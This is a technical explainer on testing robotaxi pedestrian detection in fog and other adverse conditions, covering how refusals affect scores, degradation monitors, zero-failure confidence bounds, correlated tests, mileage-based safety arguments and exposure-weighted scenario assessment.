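The same study tested a second version of the camera system, trained on corrupted images as well as clean ones. This version completed all 12 runs on a wet road, in low sun and with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, while the original completed only one. The original version failed all three runs with real raindrops, although it had coped with simulated ones at the highest severity. The real-weather route was longer, so the comparison isn't exact, but coping with simulated raindrops clearly didn't guarantee that the system could cope with real ones.

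### Slowing down as a way to pass

A car can compensate for a short detection range by driving slowly. Suppose that in fog on a wet road, the robotaxi first detects a pedestrian at 15 m. Allowing for delay and confirmation, it can stop within that distance from about 33 km/h. A fog test should therefore pass the car if the detector finds the pedestrian by 29 m at 50 km/h, or if the car has already slowed enough to stop within its shorter detection range.

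The difficulty is that the robotaxi must already have slowed down when the pedestrian appears. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it takes 2.3 s and 27 m to slow from 50 to 33 km/h. Starting to slow only when the pedestrian appears gains very little, so the car has to recognise the fog while the street is empty. Stopping altogether is also dangerous, since a driver behind may not see a car standing in the lane. The test therefore has to include where and how the robotaxi stops.

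### Scoring a car that refuses to drive

If a system can pass a test by slowing or stopping, a car that never moves will score very well. For example, two hypothetical systems, P and Q, are given the same 1,000 test drives. P refuses 600 and drives dangerously in 4 of the other 400. Q attempts all 1,000 and drives dangerously in 20.

| How refusals count | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.0% | 98.0% |
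| As passes | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| As failures | 39.6% | 98.0% |

None of these percentages is much use alone. The developers should report dangerous drives and refusals separately, and split the refusals by whether the detector would have met the stopping-distance criterion. A refusal was correct if the detector would have failed the criterion. Otherwise it was a false alarm, which delays passengers and may surprise the driver behind.

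Some driving benchmarks, such as NAVSIM-v2, combine safety and progress in one score so that a car that stands still loses points. The drawback is that the combined score can rise while safety falls. In *PriorEye*, Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) gave an existing driving system stored street-level photographs of the road ahead. In the second stage of NAVSIM-v2's hard test, the system's progress rose from 59.0 to 70.5, but its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 91.8 to 87.2. The overall score, which covers both stages and several other measures, rose from 48.9 to 49.6. For a safety argument, developers should first set a minimum for safety and then compare progress only among systems that meet it.

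Refusals also change what the tests cover. If the robotaxi always stops in dense fog, the fog tests are evidence that it recognises dense fog, but not that it detects pedestrians in fog. The developers should then take dense fog out of the ODD and keep the tests as evidence about the ODD's boundary.

### Testing the degradation monitor

The degradation monitor, the software that determines when the car should slow down, can fail like any other part of perception, as Tesla's did in some of the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

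Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor. If the detector is inadequate during 1% of driving, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. Developers need to know how many of the inadequate periods the monitor catches early enough for the car to slow down, and how often it raises a false alarm. The correct answer for each test depends on how well the detector performs, so an alarm in mist is false if the detector can cope with mist.

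Each test should also start with clean sensor data and degrade it at a realistic rate. Most corruption benchmarks apply one severity to a whole recording, but a robotaxi may drive from clear air into a fog bank or get splashed with mud by a lorry. Some tests should use conditions missing from the developers' list, such as steam, because the monitor may be the only protection against them.

A monitor can have the same weakness as the detector. One common design runs several detectors and warns when they disagree. In the 25 mph run by Vassilev and colleagues, all the detectors agreed that there was no stop sign, so such a monitor would not have given a warning. The robotaxi could instead check its sensors against fixed objects on its map. If the lidar gets no echo from a lamp post 40 m away, and nothing is blocking the view, the lidar's range has shrunk. But a steel post may return a much stronger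 echo than a dark coat, so the developers would have to measure how far away the car can still detect a pedestrian when the lidar first fails to detect the post.

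## What test results say about residual risk

An encounter with a pedestrian counts as a failure here if the robotaxi doesn't detect her early enough to stop. To estimate residual risk, the developers need to know what share of the service's encounters are failures. A benchmark score doesn't give them this share, because the same conditions occur in different proportions in the benchmark and on the road.

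### Weighting failures by exposure

The developers can calculate the share by adding up the conditions:

probability of failure per encounter = Σ eᵢ × fᵢ + eᵤ × fᵤ

Here eᵢ is the exposure to listed condition i (the share of encounters in which it is present), and fᵢ is the probability of failure in that condition. The last product uses the same two quantities for all unlisted conditions together. Every encounter has to belong to exactly one condition so that the exposures add up to 100%. Fog at night therefore needs its own entry, and an encounter with steam at night counts as unlisted.

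| Term | Source | Can a benchmark supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to a listed condition (eᵢ) | A random sample of encounters, weather records | No |
| Failure in a listed condition (fᵢ) | Tests in that condition, judged by the pass criterion | Yes, if the test data are valid and the severities occur in realistic proportions |
| Exposure to unlisted conditions (eᵤ) | The Good–Turing estimate | No |
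| Failure in unlisted conditions (fᵤ) | No direct tests | No |

Driving data can also supply failure probabilities. Adee and colleagues divided the area around their car into cells of 20 by 10 m and fitted their Bayesian network separately for each cell. This gave them a map of how often the lidar software misses an object at each position, which they can recalculate for a given condition. But they counted missed objects, mostly on motorways, so the robotaxi's developers would still have to work out how often such misses delay braking in a city.

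The sum gives a probability of failure. The risk of harm also depends on how often a late detection leads to a collision and how badly the collision hurts people. Perception failures can account for only part of the vehicle's allowed risk. In one approach that Hoss and colleagues review, the combined failure rate of perception, planning and actuation must stay below the target for the vehicle.

### The zero-failure bound

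Suppose the detector passes all of n tests in some condition. Its failure probability f could still be above zero. If the tests are independent, a detector with failure probability f passes all of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 passes with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is one in a thousand. If the failure probability were higher, the chance of 3,000 straight passes would be less than 5%. The probability that the detector is better than the bound also depends on what the developers knew before the test, so it need not be 95%. One failure in n tests raises the bound from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, and two raise it to about 6.3 ÷ n.

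The tests also have to represent the condition as it occurs on the road and all use the same version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that road tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested.

### Frames and corrupted copies

Suppose the developers record 1,000 encounters, take 50 video frames from each, and add fog to every frame at 20 severities, producing a million images. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them, the formula seems to give a bound of three in a million.

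The images are not independent, because the 1,000 images from one encounter all show the same person in the same coat in front of the same wall. If the detector has trouble with that coat, it will probably miss her in many of them. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with an effective sample size:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

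Here m is the number of images per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images from the same encounter. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

| ρ | Effective number of tests | 95% bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | about 9,900 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | about 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 removes 99% of the apparent sample.

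The developers can't measure ρ from a test without failures, since all the results are the same. They could estimate it from an earlier version that did fail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which x is the probability that a trial fails and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure. The correlation between neighbouring trials is then

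(λ − x) ÷ (1 − x)

If the earlier version missed the pedestrian in 1% of frames, but 80% of its misses were followed by another miss in the next frame, misses in neighbouring frames have a correlation of about 0.8. In this model, the correlation fades as frames get further apart. In a real encounter, much of it may persist because the coat and the wall stay the same.

The safer assumption is that ρ is 1, so each encounter counts as one trial however many images it provides. Even then, failures in different encounters can share a cause. If all 1,000 encounters come from ten foggy mornings, 100 from each, a correlation of only 0.05 between encounters on the same morning reduces the effective number of trials to 168 and raises the bound to 1.8%.

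What counts as one trial also depends on the software under test. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that approves or blocks the planner's proposals. They count each of the monitor's decisions as a trial, rather than each camera image or lidar scan behind it, and caution that successive decisions may still depend on one another.

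### The bound for the robotaxi

Suppose the developers sort a random sample of encounters and find that 94.9% took place in ordinary conditions, 5% in listed adverse conditions and 0.1% in unlisted ones. The car has passed 3 million independent tests in ordinary conditions and 3,000 in the listed adverse ones. It hasn't been tested in unlisted conditions, so the developers have to assume that it could fail every time in those conditions.

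| Conditions | Exposure | Upper bound on failure | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Listed adverse | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| Unlisted | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.105% | 100% |

The total is an upper bound of about one failure in 950 encounters. The car may be far better, but this bound is much too high to support putting it into service. One proposal that Hoss and colleagues cite would require 10 million hours between perception failures that could lead to unsafe driving. If the robotaxi meets 20 pedestrians an hour, a bound of 0.105% allows a failure every 48 hours.

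More tests of the listed conditions would hardly reduce the total. Even if the developers could prove that the detector never fails in any listed adverse condition, the total would only fall from 0.105% to 0.100%. If they halved the exposure to unlisted conditions by finding the more common ones and testing them, it would fall to about 0.055%.

### Combining several confidence bounds

The total of 0.105% doesn't have 95% confidence, even though the two test bounds in it do. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 10%. The two larger exposures and the 0.1% are point estimates with no allowance for chance.

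The developers can fix this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the four uncertain quantities, so that each gets 1.25%. These quantities are the failure probabilities in ordinary and adverse conditions, and the exposures to adverse and unlisted conditions. The chance that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so the total stays within 5% whether or not the errors are related.

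| Quantity | First calculation | With 1.25% error each |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in ordinary conditions | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 in 1,000,000 |
| Failure in adverse conditions | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| Exposure to adverse conditions | 5% | 5.5% |
| Exposure to unlisted conditions | 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| Total | 0.105% | about 0.21% |

The zero-failure bound is now 4.4 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n. The exposures assume a sample of 10,000 encounters. The last exposure is rough because it treats the number of conditions seen exactly once as a count that varies by chance. That count was ten, but it could have been ten even if the long-run average were nearly 20. Allowing for this variation accounts for almost all of the increase in the total.

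Grouping conditions needs similar care, because the bound for a group can be much tighter than the bound for a condition within it. Suppose dense fog makes up 2% of adverse encounters and light rain the other 98%. If the 3,000 tests follow these proportions, only 60 are in dense fog, so the bound is 0.1% for the group but 5% for dense fog. If the developers instead run 1,500 tests in each condition, as an equally weighted benchmark would, the bound is 0.2% for each. Weighting these bounds by exposure also gives 0.2% for the group, so the bound for fog is tighter than before but the bound for the group is looser.

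### A bound below one for unlisted conditions

Developers can't test a condition they haven't thought of, but they can check how the car handled conditions before those conditions were added to the list. Suppose reviewers find 60 pedestrian encounters under then-unlisted conditions in a random sample, and the car detected the pedestrian in time in all of them. The zero-failure bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 60 = 5%. Multiplying the unlisted term by this bound reduces it from 0.1% to 0.005%, and the total falls from 0.105% to about 0.01%.

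For this to be defensible, the 60 encounters must be selected randomly and each event counted once, as for the Good–Turing estimate. The detector must not have trained on these conditions. Reviewers also need another source, such as a fixed street camera, to identify pedestrians the car's sensors missed.

The assumption that undiscovered conditions are no more dangerous than the ones just found is harder to justify, because common conditions tend to turn up first and a rarer one could be much worse. Finding the 60 encounters also takes time. At an exposure of 0.1%, the developers have to review about 60,000 random encounters, which takes 120 weeks at 500 a week.

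There is a catch. If the car didn't fail in any of those 60,000 encounters, the developers can apply the zero-failure bound to all of them at once and get 3 ÷ 60,000 = 0.005% for every condition together, without a list. This is exactly the size of the unlisted term alone, and the numbers don't matter. With N random encounters, about eᵤ × N are in unlisted conditions, so the unlisted term is

eᵤ × 3 ÷ (eᵤ × N) = 3 ÷ N

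As long as random driving is the only evidence about unlisted conditions, testing the listed conditions can't show that the total residual risk is lower than the driving alone shows.

The list becomes useful once something fails. If the car fails five times in the 60,000 encounters, always in dense fog, the direct bound rises to about 0.018%. The developers can then fix the problem, replay the recordings through the new software and stage thousands of encounters in fog, which would take decades to collect by chance.

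To get below 3 ÷ N, the developers need separate evidence about unlisted conditions. They could get some by measuring how often the degradation monitor reacts in time to conditions that another team has kept secret from the monitor's designers. The result would apply to unlisted conditions only if the secret ones resemble them.

### Demonstrating safety by mileage

Counting failures on the road helps because it automatically includes unlisted conditions. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving this would take. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the same formula, 3 ÷ n, a fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about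 12.5 years.

That is the best case, in which no deaths occur. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety before release by test driving alone.

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and their successor, Waymo, reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 1.8 per 100 million miles, still above the human figure. Estimating the rate of more frequent events takes less driving. Police reports record 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, a rate no higher than that. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023),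 in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, treat crash rates as one of several methods that contribute to a growing confidence in safety.

Software updates weaken the mileage argument more than a shortage of cars does. Waymo's miles come from many software versions, and on a strict reading, the count restarts with every release. A developer could argue that each version is at least as safe as the last, but that argument needs evidence other than the miles. A failure rate calculated from mileage is also an average over the places and weather in which the fleet drove, so a million dry miles in Phoenix provide little evidence about safety in the robotaxi's foggy city. Most of the evidence also arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

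### Adding what the assessor already knows

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the driving record and ignores any earlier evidence from design reviews or component tests. Bayesian inference combines the two, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and if failures are rare, the unjustified details can determine the result.

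Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only a tiny lower limit on the car's fatality rate and one belief about that rate, such as 90% confidence that the car meets an engineering goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The method then uses whichever prior distribution fits these statements and gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

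For a record without deaths, the worst case is simple. If the car meets the goal ε, it only just meets it. If it doesn't, its death rate is only just above the claimed limit p, where a clean record is easiest to explain as luck. With a starting confidence θ, the confidence after n miles is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the car is as safe as a human driver starts with odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The test driving only has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor starts at 10%, the odds have to rise 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles without a death, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

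The result therefore depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at 95% confidence doesn't need any driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from backing up the neural networks with relatively simple safety systems, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A benchmark might also add to that confidence, but only for the conditions it tests. The robotaxi's assessor can't use a good fog score to justify 90% confidence about a rate that includes steam.

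The method also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many miles the vehicle drives, because the assessor never stated any belief about rates below that goal. Its advantage over the classical calculation disappears once people have died. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after 43 deaths, the method would need 78.9 billion miles to support a claim that the vehicle is 20% better than human drivers, compared with about 5 billion for the classical method.

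Moving to a new city also weakens the evidence. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles in one city. If the assessor is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, the company needs another 19 million miles there without a death. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the company needs about 170 million.

These calculations assume that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. Salako and Zhao allow the assessor to doubt this, and find that confidence first rises as the car drives without failure but eventually falls. This is because a longer perfect record makes it more plausible that the tests were too easy or that the checks missed failures. In their example for autonomous vehicles, confidence can keep growing if the record includes a few failures, but not if it is perfect.

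A cautious method can also be too optimistic if the log doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad ask how many more correct decisions an assessor should demand after a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. The answer is about 10 billion if the log records only that the monitor failed, but about 10 trillion if the assessor knows which kind of failure it was and treats the two kinds separately. These numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert their failure rates into a risk on the road. Still, the robotaxi's developers should log missed pedestrians and phantom detections separately from the start.

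### Heavy-tailed surprises

Many companies drive long distances to discover unknown scenarios, update their systems to handle them, and repeat the process. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this approach can reach a limit because surprises may have a heavy-tailed distribution. In such a distribution, a very large number of very rare conditions together make up a substantial share of driving.

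Two invented cities show the difference. In both, unlisted conditions have an exposure of 0.1%. In the first, there are ten of them, each present in one encounter in 10,000. In the second, there are 1,000, each present in one encounter in a million. The developers drive through 100,000 encounters and fix every condition they come across:

| | Ten conditions | 1,000 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure before | 0.1% | 0.1% |
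| Conditions found and fixed | 10 | about 95 |
| Exposure afterwards | almost zero | 0.09% |

In the second city, the developers have made nearly ten times as many repairs but removed only a tenth of the exposure, so another surprise is almost as likely as it was at the beginning.

The argument doesn't settle whether a real city resembles the first or the second. The developers can get an indication from their own data, since the Good–Turing estimate would drop quickly in the first city and barely change in the second.

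The table also assumes that each repair fixes only one condition, but steam, spray and dust affect the lidar's echoes in much the same way, so one repair may cover all three. If the 1,000 conditions worked through only ten mechanisms, and each mechanism could be fixed permanently with one repair, the second city's results would resemble the first's. Neural networks don't reliably generalise that well, as DeepAugment's poor results on unfamiliar image corruptions showed. Koopman's argument therefore leaves the developers to show that their repairs carry over to conditions they haven't seen, though it doesn't prove that the robotaxi is unsafe.

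### Scenario-based assessment with exposure weights

Developers can create rare situations rather than wait for them on the road, then correct the results for how often those situations occur. In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021) propose such a procedure for approving vehicles in Singapore. They extract scenarios from recorded driving, describe each with parameters such as speeds and distances, and estimate how often each value occurs. They then draw new scenarios from these distributions, taking more from the dangerous extremes, and run them in simulation. Some of the scenarios are also tested on a track and on the road.

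A test that contains too many dangerous cases overstates the failure rate, so each result needs a weight:

weight = share of the condition on the road ÷ share of the condition in the tests

Suppose dense fog occurs in 0.1% of encounters on the road but in 20% of 10,000 tests. The car fails 40 of the 2,000 fog tests and none of the others, so the raw failure rate is 0.4%. Each fog test has a weight of 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005, so the estimated failure rate on the road is 40 × 0.005 ÷ 10,000 = 0.002%. A random sample of 10,000 encounters would have contained about ten fog encounters and probably no failures.

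This makes the method far more efficient than mileage for conditions on the list, but it fails for conditions that are missing from it. If the recordings contain no steam, the tests won't either, and no weight can correct for a share of zero. The estimate is also least reliable for extreme conditions, where the developers have the fewest recordings. If dense fog is really present in 0.3% of encounters, the failure rate is three times as high as estimated, and more simulation would not reveal the error.

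Ploeg and colleagues address part of this problem with monitored deployment. After approval, the authority may restrict the vehicle to certain areas or conditions, and the developer uploads driving data almost immediately, which adds new scenarios to the database. The robotaxi's developers could use the same data to update their exposures and their estimate for unlisted conditions. But the first approval still has to rely on a database without those scenarios.

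### What the developers can claim

If the detector misses even one pedestrian in real fog, at a distance where it should find her, the developers have established a weakness. They need the rest of the calculation, including the exposures and a complete list, only to decide how urgent the repair is.

Running the old and new versions of the software on the same encounters can also reveal a regression, meaning that the update made the software worse. Suppose the new version fails 12 encounters that the old one passed and passes 3 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, there would be less than a 2% chance of the new one failing at least 12 of these 15. Encounters on which the versions agree don't affect this result, and neither does anything missing from the benchmark. But the 15 have to be separate encounters, not frames of one video. Finding no differences doesn't rule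 out a regression in conditions the benchmark doesn't cover.

A comparison between two detectors also needs its conditions stated. Tests can support the claim that detector E misses fewer pedestrians than detector F in daytime fog with 50 to 300 m visibility. Whether detector E is safer also depends on how often that fog occurs and how both detectors perform in all other conditions.

The bound on residual risk needs the longest list of conditions. For the robotaxi, the developers could write: *With 95% confidence, this software version fails to detect a pedestrian in time in at most 0.21% of encounters, provided that the exposures measured last year still apply, the tests were independent and matched real conditions, and reviewers noticed every unlisted condition in their sample.* If a wet autumn doubles the exposure to adverse conditions, they have to recalculate the bound.
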